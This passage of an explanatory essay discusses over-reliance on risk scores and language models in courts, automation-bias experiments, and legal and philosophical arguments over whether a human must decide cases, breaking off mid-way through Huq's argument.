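# Over-reliance on automated tools by judges and lawyers, and the principle that a human must decide

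## Automated tools in legal decisions and what over-reliance means

Judges, their clerks and lawyers increasingly use software to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, search case law, summarise filings and draft text. Over-reliance occurs when they accept a wrong answer from such a tool in a case they would have got right alone. To guard against this, courts and legislators have adopted the principle that a person must make the legal decision and answer for it. How much protection the principle gives depends on how people respond to a machine's answer, which psychologists who worked on aircraft cockpits were studying in the 1990s.

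### The tools, and who uses them

A risk score is a statistical estimate that a defendant will miss court or reoffend. Judges receive it as advice when deciding on pretrial release and sentencing, and parole boards use similar scores. The best-known American instruments are COMPAS, supplied by the company Equivant, and the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). People often call risk-scoring tools AI, which makes them sound more complex than they are. In *Man and Machine*, a review of the research, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that most instruments in use appear to rest on classical statistics. The PSA, for instance, combines nine factors. Their weights seem to come from a standard regression, and the designers rounded them to whole numbers to make scoring easy.

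The scores predict outcomes only moderately well. Researchers usually grade them by the "area under the curve", which is the chance that a randomly picked person who later missed court or reoffended had a higher score than a randomly picked person who did not. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect instrument gets 1. Studies of six pretrial instruments found values between 0.64 and 0.73. A judge who sees a score therefore has advice that is better than chance but still often wrong, and she may know things the formula leaves out, such as whether the defendant showed remorse.

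Language models, AI systems that produce text, come into a case at more points. Wu, in *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, describes the routine of Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas. Before a hearing he feeds the filings into a tool that produces a timeline of the case, a job that would take his law clerks up to an hour. He may then ask for questions to put to a lawyer, or for the weak points in the plaintiff's argument. In areas of law he knows well he sometimes has the tool draft the ruling, but only after he has decided. The order matters. A flawed draft meets a judge who already has a view to hold it against, whereas a timeline that leaves out an event may reach him before he has any reason to miss it. (Rodriguez told Wu that he does his own preparation as well.)

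Lawyers use language models for research and to prepare the documents they file. The best-known errors are fabricated citations, in which the model invents or misreports cases, quotations or holdings. A few judges have also had to withdraw rulings over similar errors.

Nobody knows exactly how common AI use is among judges. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, surveyed a random sample of 502 of 1,738 American federal judges, and 112 answered. Over 60% of respondents had used an AI tool at least once in their judicial work, most often for legal research, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026). Rules differ between chambers. Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* reports that one judge in three permits or encourages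 staff to use AI, while 20% forbid it and nearly 18% discourage it. More than three quarters of the sample did not answer, and those who did may well be the judges more interested in the subject. Litigants often cannot tell whether a judge has used AI. In Brazil, only 5.5% of judges systematically disclose their use of it, according to National Council of Justice figures cited in Motta's *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (2026).

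These are all forms of assisted judging, in which a judge consults a tool but keeps the final decision. In automated adjudication, a system's output would settle the case without a human deciding it. For example, a program might work out a small money claim and issue the order itself. Criminal courts do not use risk scores that way. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that a human adjudicator makes the final decision with or without a score. The distinction is clear on paper, but in practice a judge who signed every recommended order without reading it would still count as assisted.

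### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than it deserves and to discount evidence against it. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied it in pilots of highly computerised aircraft. They described people who use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that the pilot checks the aid instead of the aircraft.

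Over-reliance can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when a judge detains a defendant because of a score computed from someone else's record. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it, as when a lawyer relies on an overruled case because the research software showed no warning.

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes the classic experiment. Eighty students flew simulated flights, following a moving target with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. They knew the aid could fail and that the instruments were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, and students without it missed 0.18. On another six events, the aid gave instructions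 that contradicted the instruments, and students followed them 3.92 times on average.

The aided group still did better overall, with 88.67 events right against 83.68 for the unaided group. On the 88 of 100 events where the aid worked, the aided group got 83.03 right, against 71.85 for the unaided group.

The aided students' total almost exactly matched the aid's own, but they did not simply obey it. Skitka's averages imply, by subtraction, that they responded correctly to about 5.6 of the 12 events on which the aid failed and incorrectly to about 5 of the 88 on which it worked, so their corrections and errors roughly cancelled out.

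Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 more students. Adding a second crew member, telling students they must verify every directive, and displaying the word "Verify" beside each directive on the screen made no difference to either kind of error. Teaching students about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 under ordinary training, but did not reduce omission errors. The failure of the verification prompts should slightly concern lawyers, who are usually advised to verify AI output, although the students, unlike lawyers, had no licence to lose. The earlier experiment is also relevant to law, because students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds.

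People can wrongly accept advice for reasons other than automation bias. One is anchoring, the pull of an initial suggestion, whatever its source. For example, a prosecutor's proposed sentence can anchor a judge even when no automated tool is involved. To separate anchoring from automation bias, an experimenter has to give people the same wrong suggestion under a human label and under a machine label. Complacency is a failure of monitoring, in which an operator with other things to do stops checking a system that has been working well. It shows up as skipped checks, while automation bias shows up as wrong decisions. In a 2010 review of the research on complacency and automation bias, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to each.

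Algorithm aversion is the opposite of over-reliance, in that people reject good advice because they distrust algorithms. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which people turned against an algorithm after they saw it err, even though it outperformed humans overall. One lawyer could plausibly show both tendencies, trusting a research tool until one of its errors embarrasses her and then refusing to use it.

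### What newer experiments add

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, concludes that automation bias did not disappear with the crude cockpit aids of the 1990s. It cites evidence of the bias in AI-assisted medical diagnosis, and a study in which people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted toward the model's opinions, both in the text and in their own views. The strength and duration of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. People follow wrong advice because they overlook signs of error or because they think the system's judgement is better than their own.

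Bengio and colleagues also describe Beck and colleagues' randomised experiment with 2,784 participants. Online workers in the United States checked greenhouse-gas figures against tables from company reports. Each figure came with the words "according to the AI", though the researchers had prepared the suggestions by hand to control the errors. Each participant saw ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which carried a wrong suggestion.

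Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. Bengio and colleagues report that this extra effort led them to accept more suggestions, including more wrong ones. They do not report that these participants also wrongly rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their overall accuracy was no worse. It was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though the gap disappeared in the fuller statistical models.

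Participants with a favourable view of AI accepted more errors and were less accurate. This is only a correlation, and Beck and colleagues had attitude scores for just 1,230 of the 2,784 participants. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth had no effect. It also made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all incorrect, which is in tension with the statement by Bengio and colleagues that early interactions with a system strongly shape later behaviour.

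For law, the breakdown by type of error may matter most. Participants caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of numbers from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the definitions. An invented case name is rather like a misspelt number, since anyone who looks it up will find that the case does not exist, while a real case cited for something it does not hold is more like an error of definition.

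The other 69% may not all reflect over-reliance, because Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, and some of these people would surely have misread the tables unaided.

### Measuring over-reliance

To show over-reliance, a researcher has to find out what someone would have decided without the tool. She can ask reviewers to commit to an answer before they see the advice, or she can have a comparable group work without the tool, as half of Skitka's students did. She also needs a right answer to score decisions against. Missed court dates and new offences provide a fairly clear one, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, but the legal correctness of an opinion is much harder to measure.

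In an invented example, a court office has 1,000 files, each with a yes-or-no question and a known right answer. A reviewer working without the tool gets 120 files wrong, and the tool gets 80 wrong. Both are wrong in 20 files, so only the tool is wrong in 60 and only the reviewer is wrong in 100.

Suppose the reviewer now sees the tool's answer before she decides. The tool is wrong in 60 files that she would have got right alone, and she accepts its answer in 24 of them. It is right in 100 files that she would have got wrong alone, and she accepts its answer in 70 of them. Where she and the tool agree, she changes nothing.

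| Who would be right separately | Files | Errors after the reviewer sees the tool's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 820 | 0 |
| Only the reviewer | 60 | 24 |
| Only the tool | 100 | 30 |
| Neither | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 74 |

Her rate of over-reliance is 24 in 60, or 40%. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice in a case one would get wrong alone, and she does this in 30 of 100 such cases. Even so, she makes 24 + 30 + 20 = 74 errors with the tool, fewer than the 120 she would make alone and the 80 the tool makes. A person can therefore over-rely on a tool and still make fewer errors with it than alone, as Skitka's students did.

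She does only slightly better than the tool, though. If *a* is the rate of over-reliance and *b* the rate of under-reliance, she makes 60*a* + 100*b* + 20 errors. She improves on her unaided work as long as 60*a* + 100*b* stays below 100, but she improves on the tool only while it stays below 60, and here it is 54. If she accepted six more wrong answers, she would make 80 errors, the same number as the tool alone or a reviewer who always defers to it (*a* = 1, *b* = 0).

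Counting overrides, the human decisions that depart from the tool's recommendation, would not reveal any of this. The reviewer overrides the tool 66 times, correcting an error 36 times and introducing one 30 times. Few overrides can mean that the reviewer defers to the tool or that the tool is good, and many can mean that she is vigilant or stubborn. This ambiguity matters for experiments with judges, who often override risk scores.

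The total also doesn't show who bears the errors. Seeing the tool's answer prevents a mistake for 70 people but causes one for 24 others who would have had the right result without it.

### The human-decision principle

A defender of the tool can point to the 70, but the 24 may reasonably ask who decided their case. The human-decision principle is meant to guarantee an answer by requiring that a person, not a machine, make the legal decision and take responsibility for it. However, someone may take responsibility for a decision without really making it, for example by signing an order without having weighed anything. The principle does not by itself forbid tools or settle how far a judge may rely on them.

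Views on whether a human must make legal decisions fall into roughly four groups. Some people hold that a human must always decide, however accurate the machine is, because the state owes anyone it judges a decision by someone who can answer for it. Others would let machines decide where they decide better than humans, because an avoidable mistake does the same harm whether a person or a machine makes it. A third group would let machines assist a human who decides, so that the court gains the tool's accuracy and keeps the judge's knowledge of the case. This is the closest of the four to how courts now use risk scores. A fourth group replies that human review is a weak safeguard, because people who check a machine's work miss too many of its errors.

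## The case that a human must decide, however accurate the machine

Suppose a court had a machine that made no mistakes. It would apply the law correctly in every case, treat similar defendants alike and never invent a citation. Over-reliance would disappear, since there would be no wrong advice to accept. People who hold that a human must always decide think the court would still owe the defendant something the machine could not supply.

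Many defenders of human judges stop short of saying that a human must decide however accurate the machine is. Stern (2024), in *Commentary on John Tasioulas*, reports a strong belief in most jurisdictions that AI should not replace judicial decisions, "at least for the present". That qualification ties the belief to what machines can do now. Complaints about bias, invented cases and secret code are limited in the same way, because a good enough machine would not have these problems.

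In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, the philosopher John Tasioulas (2023) looks for objections to AI judges that would hold however much the technology improved. He argues that the debate has focused too much on outputs, such as whether decisions conform to the law, and neglected process, by which he means explainability, answerability and reciprocity. Because a perfect machine would produce the right outputs, the intrinsic case for human judges has to rest on process.

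### A judge who could stand trial

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, two American law professors, rest their version on democracy. Their term is role-reversibility, and Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue roughly as follows:

1. In a democracy, whoever judges others should be vulnerable in turn to the process and effects of judgment.
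2. A machine is not vulnerable in this way, since it cannot stand trial or go to prison.
3. So machines should not take over the judging of people, even if they do it better.

The first premise needs the most defence. A juror who convicts someone applies a law that she also lives under, and she could one day be tried under it herself. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think this role-reversibility gives judgment a "there but for the grace of god" quality and makes it a form of self-rule. Their main example is the criminal jury, although they concede that role-reversibility was not the historical reason for having juries. They joke that the legal system will be ready for robo-judges when it has robo-defendants, which is a fair statement of their view. They object to the asymmetry between judge and judged, so a machine that could itself lose something in court might pass their test.

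Sonali Chakravarti, who studies juries, writes in *AI is showing up in court cases* (2026) that jurors imagine themselves in the defendant's place, and that the possibility of hurting an innocent person weighs on them. She considers that weight part of judgment. An AI system assesses how much uncertainty there is, but jurors must also ask what kind of doubt they have, and whether it calls for more discussion or means that the evidence is too thin.

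For Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, role-reversibility must matter even when a human and a machine would reach the same verdict. Jurors who feel the weight of the decision may reach better verdicts, but a perfect machine would reach those verdicts too. Nor does role-reversibility depend on what jurors feel, since even a bored juror who never imagines herself on trial satisfies the condition.

Human judges do not always meet the condition that judge and judged could exchange places. A judge who is a citizen can order a foreigner's deportation, though no court could ordinarily deport her, and adult judges sentence children. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that these judges are still subject to the courts in general, even if they could not face the same order. But that makes the exchange of places rather weak, especially in deportation, where the stakes are very high. They could instead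 accept that such practices fall short of the ideal. That would be consistent, but their argument would then also count against many human judges.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) raises a different objection in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, accepting the ideal of role-reversibility but arguing that it serves substantive ends which AI judges might achieve in another way. If its value is that judges hold back from cruelty they would not risk suffering themselves, designers could build a machine that stays within humane limits without being vulnerable. Role-reversibility would then be necessary only for human judges.

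The objection works if self-rule is a means to good treatment, but not if self-rule simply consists in citizens judging one another. A defender could point out that few people would let a poll replace an election, even if the poll were good enough to predict the winner. The comparison has some force, but a trial, unlike an election, has a right answer about who did what, and an innocent defendant may care more about the court reaching that answer than about taking part in self-government.

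Equality can also count in favour of machines. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, start from relational theories, which hold that people are free and equal when nobody dominates them or ranks above them. An official with discretion has power over the people whose cases she decides. They argue that automating the decision removes this discretion and so realises the rule of law more completely. They acknowledge that relational theories can be read differently.

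Their argument looks strongest for rules such as a benefit formula, which a legislature can write down and publish. It is harder to make for sentencing, where someone has to settle how much a bad childhood or a late apology should count. If the machine learns this from past cases, its designers, whom the defendant will never meet, may hold much of the discretion over his sentence that the judge used to have.

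### Reasons, and someone to answer for them

In *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, Pasquale wants lawyers to add the principle in his title to the one that lawyers resisting autocrats have invoked, "a rule of law, not of men". He argues that the rule of law requires people to take personal responsibility for decisions. Managers and bureaucrats can avoid that responsibility by using an algorithm to impose a result that no one appears to have chosen. He concludes that a humane legal order needs due process, appeals and intelligible explanations "from persons, for persons".

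Part of Pasquale's argument would not apply to a perfect tool. Pasquale warns that without such protections, unfair algorithmic decisions may go unchallenged or even undetected, but an error-free machine would make no unfair decisions. The point about responsibility would still apply. But a government that installs a machine can take responsibility for the whole system, by paying compensation or losing the next election. Pasquale needs a further reason why somebody must take responsibility for each decision.

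The duty to give sincere reasons might require a human to decide, however accurate the machine. In *Judicial Sincerity* (2008), the legal scholar Micah Schwartzman argued that the duty is a matter of legitimacy. Judges direct the force of the state against people, so they owe those people a justification that they themselves believe. Applied to machines, the argument is that a language model can produce an opinion but believes nothing, so its opinion doesn't give the sincere justification that people are owed.

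Margaret Satterthwaite, the United Nations Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, reports in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (2025) that some judges she consulted said AI cannot reason and therefore cannot give reasoned decisions. This is a weak basis for a permanent rule because it is a claim about what AI can do, and a machine that always reached the right result by legal argument would largely refute it.

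The sincerity argument does not depend on how accurate the machine is, because a machine's opinion could be legally flawless and still misstate how the machine reached its result. Human opinions can do that too, as when a judge decides on a hunch and finds the authorities afterwards, or signs what her clerk drafted. A defender of the argument can reply that a judge who signs an opinion adopts its reasons, and that other judges can hold her to them in the next case. But an engineer could probably hold a machine to its stated reasons more reliably. The remaining difference is that nobody takes responsibility for the machine's reasons, which matters only if a justification has to come from someone.

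Juries usually convict without giving reasons, and in *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010) the European Court of Human Rights accepted this so long as the accused can understand the verdict. Juries therefore do worst by the standard of reasons, yet they are the institution that Brennan-Marquez and Henderson most admire. Anyone who accepts both the argument from reasons and the argument from role-reversibility has to explain why a jury that gives no reasons is acceptable and a machine that publishes its reasons is not. The explanation presumably depends on who the jurors are, which is the role-reversibility argument again.

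Answerability to the person judged is a more direct reason for wanting an identifiable decider:

1. A court that imposes a loss on someone owes her an account of the decision, from whoever made it.
2. To give that account is to stand behind the decision, which includes hearing her objection and accepting blame if the objection is good.
3. A machine cannot accept blame.
4. So if a machine decides, nobody can give her the account she is owed.

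The book-chapter version of Tasioulas's essay opens with a passage from Plato's *Laws* that helps explain the first premise. Plato describes two kinds of doctor. One treats slaves and hands out prescriptions like a tyrant, without discussing the illness with them. The other treats free people, talks with the patient and prescribes nothing until he has persuaded him. The two might well prescribe the same medicine, but only the free patient has the benefit of being consulted and persuaded first.

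Legal philosophers often call that something dignity. In *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure* (2011), Jeremy Waldron contrasted judging a person with deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house. A person has her own view of what she did and why, and a court must consider it. Some judges Satterthwaite consulted said only a human finding of guilt could guarantee a criminal defendant's dignity. She also quotes a 2025 decision in which Pakistan's Supreme Court traced the legitimacy of justice to "the belief that a fellow human has truly listened, understood and acted with conscience".

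That sentence makes legitimacy depend on a belief, which may change. If the public came to trust automated courts, an argument from public trust would favour them. The dignity argument has to be that a defendant would be right to mind being judged by a machine, even if most people had got used to it. A separate argument, in Tamez and Symons's *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, concerns the dignity of judicial office, which, unlike a person's intrinsic worth, can be diminished. On that account, the harm is to the institution, and a defendant who received a correct and well-explained decision might have no complaint of her own.

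Judges in practice answer for less than the argument implies. They are generally immune from lawsuits over their rulings, and they rarely discuss a case once they have decided it. The losing party gets a hearing, usually a written judgment, and an appeal. An automated court could offer the last two, and something resembling the first. What it could not offer is a person who has to live with having been wrong, and it is hard to say how much that is worth to someone who has just lost her home. (Whether a judge who merely approves a machine's order answers for it in this sense is a separate question.)

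Tasioulas says that replacing a human judge with AI could lose explainability, answerability and reciprocity, but that these potential losses do not by themselves show that AI can never properly replace a human judge. On this view, greater accuracy could justify the losses in some courts but not in others. This position is more modest than the claim that a human must always decide, and easier to defend.

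### Mercy and hard cases

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson later tied their argument to mercy, drawing on Aristotle and Seneca among others. The premises of Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, are these:

1. Mercy is central to a humane legal system.
2. Role-reversibility facilitates mercy.
3. Mercy is impossible to automate, even in principle.
4. So some judgments should stay human, even if machines become better in every utilitarian sense.

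UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary of a lecture that Brennan-Marquez gave in February 2026, gives the reasoning behind the third premise. Justice concerns what people deserve, while mercy is by definition undeserved, and legal rules cannot fully explain it. The summary also gives a more cautious version of the conclusion, that the merciful part of judgment will be "far harder to automate". If mercy is only hard to automate, a good enough machine might manage it, and the argument no longer establishes a permanent limit.

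A programmer could imitate mercy by having the machine take a year off every twentieth sentence, or by training it on past acts of leniency. A defender of the argument would reply that the first scheme is a lottery and the second is a rule, and that a defendant who fits a rule has a claim to its benefit, whereas mercy is more like a gift and needs a giver who was free to refuse. This reply seems right, but it makes the third premise true more or less by definition, so the argument then depends on the first premise. The defender still has to explain why a humane system should depend on gifts from judges if its sentences already take account of everything that bears on what the defendant deserves.

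One could answer that a state that always exacts what it is owed is harsh. But a judge who shows mercy to one defendant and not the next, when neither deserves it, treats like cases differently, and her sympathy may follow class or race. The lecture summary itself raises the question of whether the "human essence" of legal decisions is worth preserving, given human bias and error.

Presidents and governors can also show mercy by granting pardons, so a state could let a machine set the sentence and leave mercy to a human with the power to pardon. But most prisoners have little chance of a pardon, while every convicted defendant comes before a sentencing judge.

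Where judges have discretion, it is also unclear what accuracy would mean. Child custody law typically requires a judge to do what is best for the child, and two careful judges can disagree about what that is without either misreading the law. If the law fixes no single answer, there is no correct one for a machine to find, and it can only choose among those the law allows.

Chakravarti draws on the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who separates calculation from judgment. For Smith, judgment requires people to deliberate about how ethical ideals apply in particular conditions and to grapple with other people's views of what is at stake. This leads readily to a democratic argument that choices the law leaves open are small acts of government, and that people should make them. The argument covers civil disputes that have nothing to do with mercy. Its weakness is that a legislature could make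 those choices in advance, by writing more detailed rules or by approving the values built into a machine. A custody code detailed enough to remove all discretion would probably be a bad one, but that is an objection to its results, which are outside the intrinsic case.

### The right to a human judge

A litigant who wants to refuse an automated judge needs a right that a court will recognise. In her report to the UN General Assembly (A/80/169), Special Rapporteur Satterthwaite argues that the guarantee of an independent and impartial tribunal includes a right of access to a human judge, and that a person's right to choose counsel includes a right to a human lawyer. She recommends that states uphold both rights. She is an independent expert, and her reports do not bind states.

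The treaty rights to a fair hearing do not expressly require a human judge or lawyer. Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) guarantees a hearing by a "competent, independent and impartial tribunal established by law", and Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) uses nearly the same words. Both give a person facing a criminal charge the right to legal assistance of their own choosing.

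Satterthwaite relies on Article 14 and on General Comment No. 32, the interpretation of it that the UN Human Rights Committee issued in 2007. She sets out what they require and then states her conclusion without the steps in between. She does not discuss Article 6. A reconstruction from her materials might run:

1. Article 14 entitles everyone to a competent, independent and impartial tribunal, and General Comment No. 32 allows no exceptions.
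2. Independence means that judges decide without improper pressure from any quarter. Impartiality means that they keep personal bias out of their decisions and also appear impartial to a reasonable observer.
3. Only someone with a mind of her own can resist pressure or set a prejudice aside.
4. A machine has no mind of its own in this sense.
5. So a tribunal must have a human judge.

Steps 3 and 4 come from neither the treaty nor the comment. A critic could say that the standards in step 2 only guard against the ways human judges go wrong, and that a machine meets them rather well because it has no career to protect and no friends to favour.

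Satterthwaite's material suggests, in reply, that the pressure moves to whoever makes the machine. Governments and companies can influence a tool's design and training, and claims of trade secrecy may keep judges from inspecting it. She describes Chinese courts in which AI tools monitor and evaluate judges' decisions, which gives the judges an incentive to conform. These are good reasons to refuse a machine that a ministry or vendor controls, but they do not rule out one that the judiciary owns and whose code and training data are public.

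European case law offers a little more support. In *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v. Iceland* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights said that a tribunal is by its nature composed of judges selected for their technical competence and moral integrity. Software might be competent, but moral integrity sounds like a quality of persons. However, the case was about irregular judicial appointments, not machines. The Court also treats the Convention as a "living instrument" and interprets it in the light of present conditions, so what the drafters took for granted in 1950 need not settle the matter.

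The word "hearing" may be the best textual support for requiring a human to decide. If hearing a person means taking in her side as someone who could answer her, then a machine that processes her submissions has not heard her. But neither treaty defines hearing this way. A lawyer would have to argue for that reading on grounds of dignity and answerability, so the human-rights argument gives the philosophical case a legal form but still depends on it.

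The right to a human lawyer needs a separate argument. Both treaties let a defendant defend himself in person, and he might choose to do so with a machine's help, so the right to a human lawyer cannot be a duty to use one. Satterthwaite worries more that governments may replace free legal aid with cheaper AI programs and leave poorer litigants without counsel, which she calls unacceptable. Her stated reason is that technology cannot offer the full services of a lawyer, which would no longer be true of a perfect legal program. An argument that holds even against such a program would have to appeal to the relationship between lawyer and client, in which the lawyer owes the client loyalty and can lose her licence for betraying him.

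She does not object to machines that help people who would otherwise have none, and describes AI tools that draft complaints for asylum-seekers and prepare court forms for people without a lawyer. She also cites a field study in which 90% of legal aid professionals with free access to AI products reported higher productivity. More productive lawyers might represent more people, which would serve the right to a human lawyer better than banning the software.

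### Parking fines, sentences and custody disputes

The arguments that a human must decide apply quite differently to a fine, a prison sentence and a dispute over a child. Nobody who holds this position seems very troubled by machines deciding parking fines.

| Argument | Parking fine | Prison sentence | Custody dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-reversibility | Applies, but little is at stake | Applies most clearly | Applies, since judges can lose custody too |
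| Reasons and answerability | The rule and a photograph may be account enough | The defendant can ask why he deserves this term | Both parents can ask why the judge preferred the other |
| Mercy | Cancelling the fine is a small kindness | Central | Little room, since kindness to one parent costs the other |
| Right to a human judge | Access to one on request may be enough | Applies in full | Applies in full |

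Applied strictly, role-reversibility and answerability would rule out fixed penalties, which existed long before anyone proposed AI judges. A camera records a car's speed, a computer finds the owner, and a notice arrives for an amount set by law. Nobody may have considered the driver's circumstances.

Defenders of human judgment can accept this in two ways. They can say that legislators, who also drive, made the decision when they fixed the penalty, and that the camera only establishes a fact. Or they can say that the driver may take the matter to court. The European Court of Human Rights relied on this second point in *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), when it held that a state may let administrative authorities punish minor traffic offences if the accused can bring the decision before a tribunal that meets the standards of Article 6.

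Satterthwaite's phrase, "access to a human judge", fits that arrangement. She notes that some states use or are considering automated decisions, supervised by a human judge, for high-volume matters such as air passenger complaints, and she does not condemn this outright. But she refuses to exempt small claims as a class. She writes that a litigant may depend heavily on a small sum and should not have to give up human adjudication to pursue it.

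A right to see a judge on request is weaker than a rule that a human must always decide. A driver who pays because he is afraid of court, or does not know that he can object, never meets a judge. Defenders of the rule who accept this for speeding need a principle that explains why sentencing should be different. Perhaps the best one is that a human must decide when the decision requires a judgment about the person, such as how blameworthy he is or whether he is a fit parent, but not when it requires only a finding about an event. Under that principle, a human would normally have to decide sentences but not speeding cases. Some speeding cases do call for a judgment about the person, such as when the driver was rushing a sick child to hospital. The legal scholars Aziz Huq and Eugene Volokh, who give more weight to the quality of the decision, would not reserve even sentencing for humans as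 a matter of principle.

The arguments mostly rule out replacing the judge but allow tools that help her. A judge with a perfect research tool can still stand trial, give her own reasons and show mercy. Recent statements from the legal profession generally take the same position. *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, in Scottish Legal News, reports that Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, accepts AI for summarising large volumes of material but would never let it replace human judges. Gabrielle Appleby, who began studying how to regulate and support judges in 2012, also wrote about the subject in *Returning to the Human Judge in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

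Kralik (2026), a retired judge, takes a stricter view in *The thinking judge cannot be automated*. Judges could use AI as a tool, but they would have to personally read the key pleadings and evidence, assess the law and the witnesses' credibility, and write the essential parts of the decision. This fits the argument from sincere reasons, because a judge who never worked through the reasons holds them only formally. Kralik's view also appears to rule out practices like that of Xavier Rodriguez, the Texas judge who sometimes has a tool draft the ruling after he has decided, unless someone can specify which parts of a ruling are inessential and could be left to the tool.

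Satterthwaite doubts that anyone can reliably distinguish assistance from interference. A summary that plays down some of the evidence may lead the judge to disregard it, and a tool that rewrites a judgment for clarity may change its legal meaning. A perfect tool would avoid these faults, but a judge who knew that it was never wrong about the law or the facts would have no reason to depart from its answer on either. It is unclear what would then be left for her to decide. Defenders of the principle that a human must decide could limit the machine to preparatory work. Or they could let it answer every question that has a correct answer, and reserve for the judge decisions about mercy and the choices that the law leaves open.

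The question of which parts of a case a machine may handle is also becoming a constitutional one. A paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith, Howard & Edezhath on Charting the Gulf Between Artificial Intelligence and Judging* (2026) proposes a way to identify where in adjudication high-performing models can be used without violating due process.

Requiring a human to decide leads to more errors when the machine is more accurate. In the invented court office with 1,000 files, the reviewer working alone made 120 errors and the tool made 80, so insisting on the unaided human would give 40 more people the wrong result. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez openly accept this, since they would keep some judgments human even if machines were better in every utilitarian sense. A defendant facing prison may not accept it. If the right to a human judge belongs to him, he should presumably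 be able to waive it and take the more accurate machine. An argument from dignity or answerability can allow that, because it rests on what he is owed. Role-reversibility makes a waiver harder to justify, because citizens practise self-rule together, and it is not clear that one defendant can give it up on everyone's behalf.

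## The case that machines may decide where they decide better

Two American law professors support a defendant who would give up a human judge to face fewer errors. Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, argues that courts should in principle accept a machine as a judge once its opinions are as good as those of the judges it would replace. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, finds no general right to a human decision and suggests that people might do better with a right to a machine that works properly. Both argue that if a machine does a legal task better than people do, being a machine is no reason to refuse it, though neither thought, when he wrote, that machines were ready to take over the courts.

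### Judge the opinion, not its author

Volokh imagines a program that regularly beats human lawyers in brief-writing competitions. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. What people need from a judge is sound decisions, with opinions that justify them. How the judge arrives at them matters only as a means to that end.
2. The right comparison for a program is the average human who does the job, since the humans it would replace aren't perfect either.
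3. The test of a legal opinion is whether it persuades expert readers that the result is right.
4. A program that can write persuasive briefs for either side can also write an opinion for each possible result and choose the most persuasive one.
5. So if its opinions persuade experts at least as often as human judges' opinions do, it is fit to decide.

Volokh proposes comparing a program with human judges in what he calls the Modified John Henry Test, after the folk hero who raced a steam drill. The program and, say, ten average judges would decide the same ten cases. A panel, perhaps of retired judges, would then rate the opinions without knowing who wrote which. Fact-finding needs a different test because it should be judged on accuracy rather than persuasiveness. Volokh would show the contestants recorded testimony from cases in which the organisers already know who is lying.

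The third step is the worrying one. Volokh chooses persuasion as the test because lawyers disagree about what is fair, wise or correct, while a reader can always say whether an opinion convinced her. The program compares the most persuasive opinion for each possible result and picks the result whose opinion is most persuasive. Suppose the best opinion for a tenant would convince 80 of 100 judges who read it alone, and the best opinion for the landlord would convince 78. The program finds for the tenant and scores 80, although most of those 80 judges would have accepted the opposite result just as readily. Volokh replies that retired judges have decades of practice in resisting skilled persuaders, and that nobody can ask more of an opinion than that such people accept it over the alternatives. That seems fair, but only if the panel also reads the opinions for the other results.

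Volokh expects courts to introduce the program gradually, starting with drafts of opinions for a judge to check. If judges almost never had to revise the drafts, the court could promote the program and stop checking every one, as a law firm does when it makes an associate a partner. But judges might accept the drafts because of automation bias. Volokh also requires the program to pass the blind test, which is much better evidence because the panel doesn't know which opinions the machine wrote and so can't defer to it.

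Why promote the program at all, if a judge could keep using its drafts? Volokh answers that a judge with the last word can bring her prejudices back in, such as sympathy for a good-looking litigant or friendship with a lawyer. A program may learn prejudices from past cases, but they are easier to find. A tester can give it the same case twice, changing only the defendant's race, and have it forget the first version in between. Nobody can do that to a human judge. (He adds that American courts would need a constitutional amendment first, since the Constitution presupposes human judges who swear oaths and draw salaries.)

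### A right to a machine that works

Huq starts from the person on the receiving end of a government decision, and asks what a right to a human decision would give her:

1. People design every machine, choose its data and maintain it, so a right to some human involvement would be satisfied almost automatically. The right has to mean that a person steps in after the machine has classified this particular individual.
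2. Such a right needs a justification. It might rest on accuracy, on the individual's interest in taking part, on the state's duty to give her case reasoned and individual consideration, or on wider social effects.
3. None of these supports a general right.
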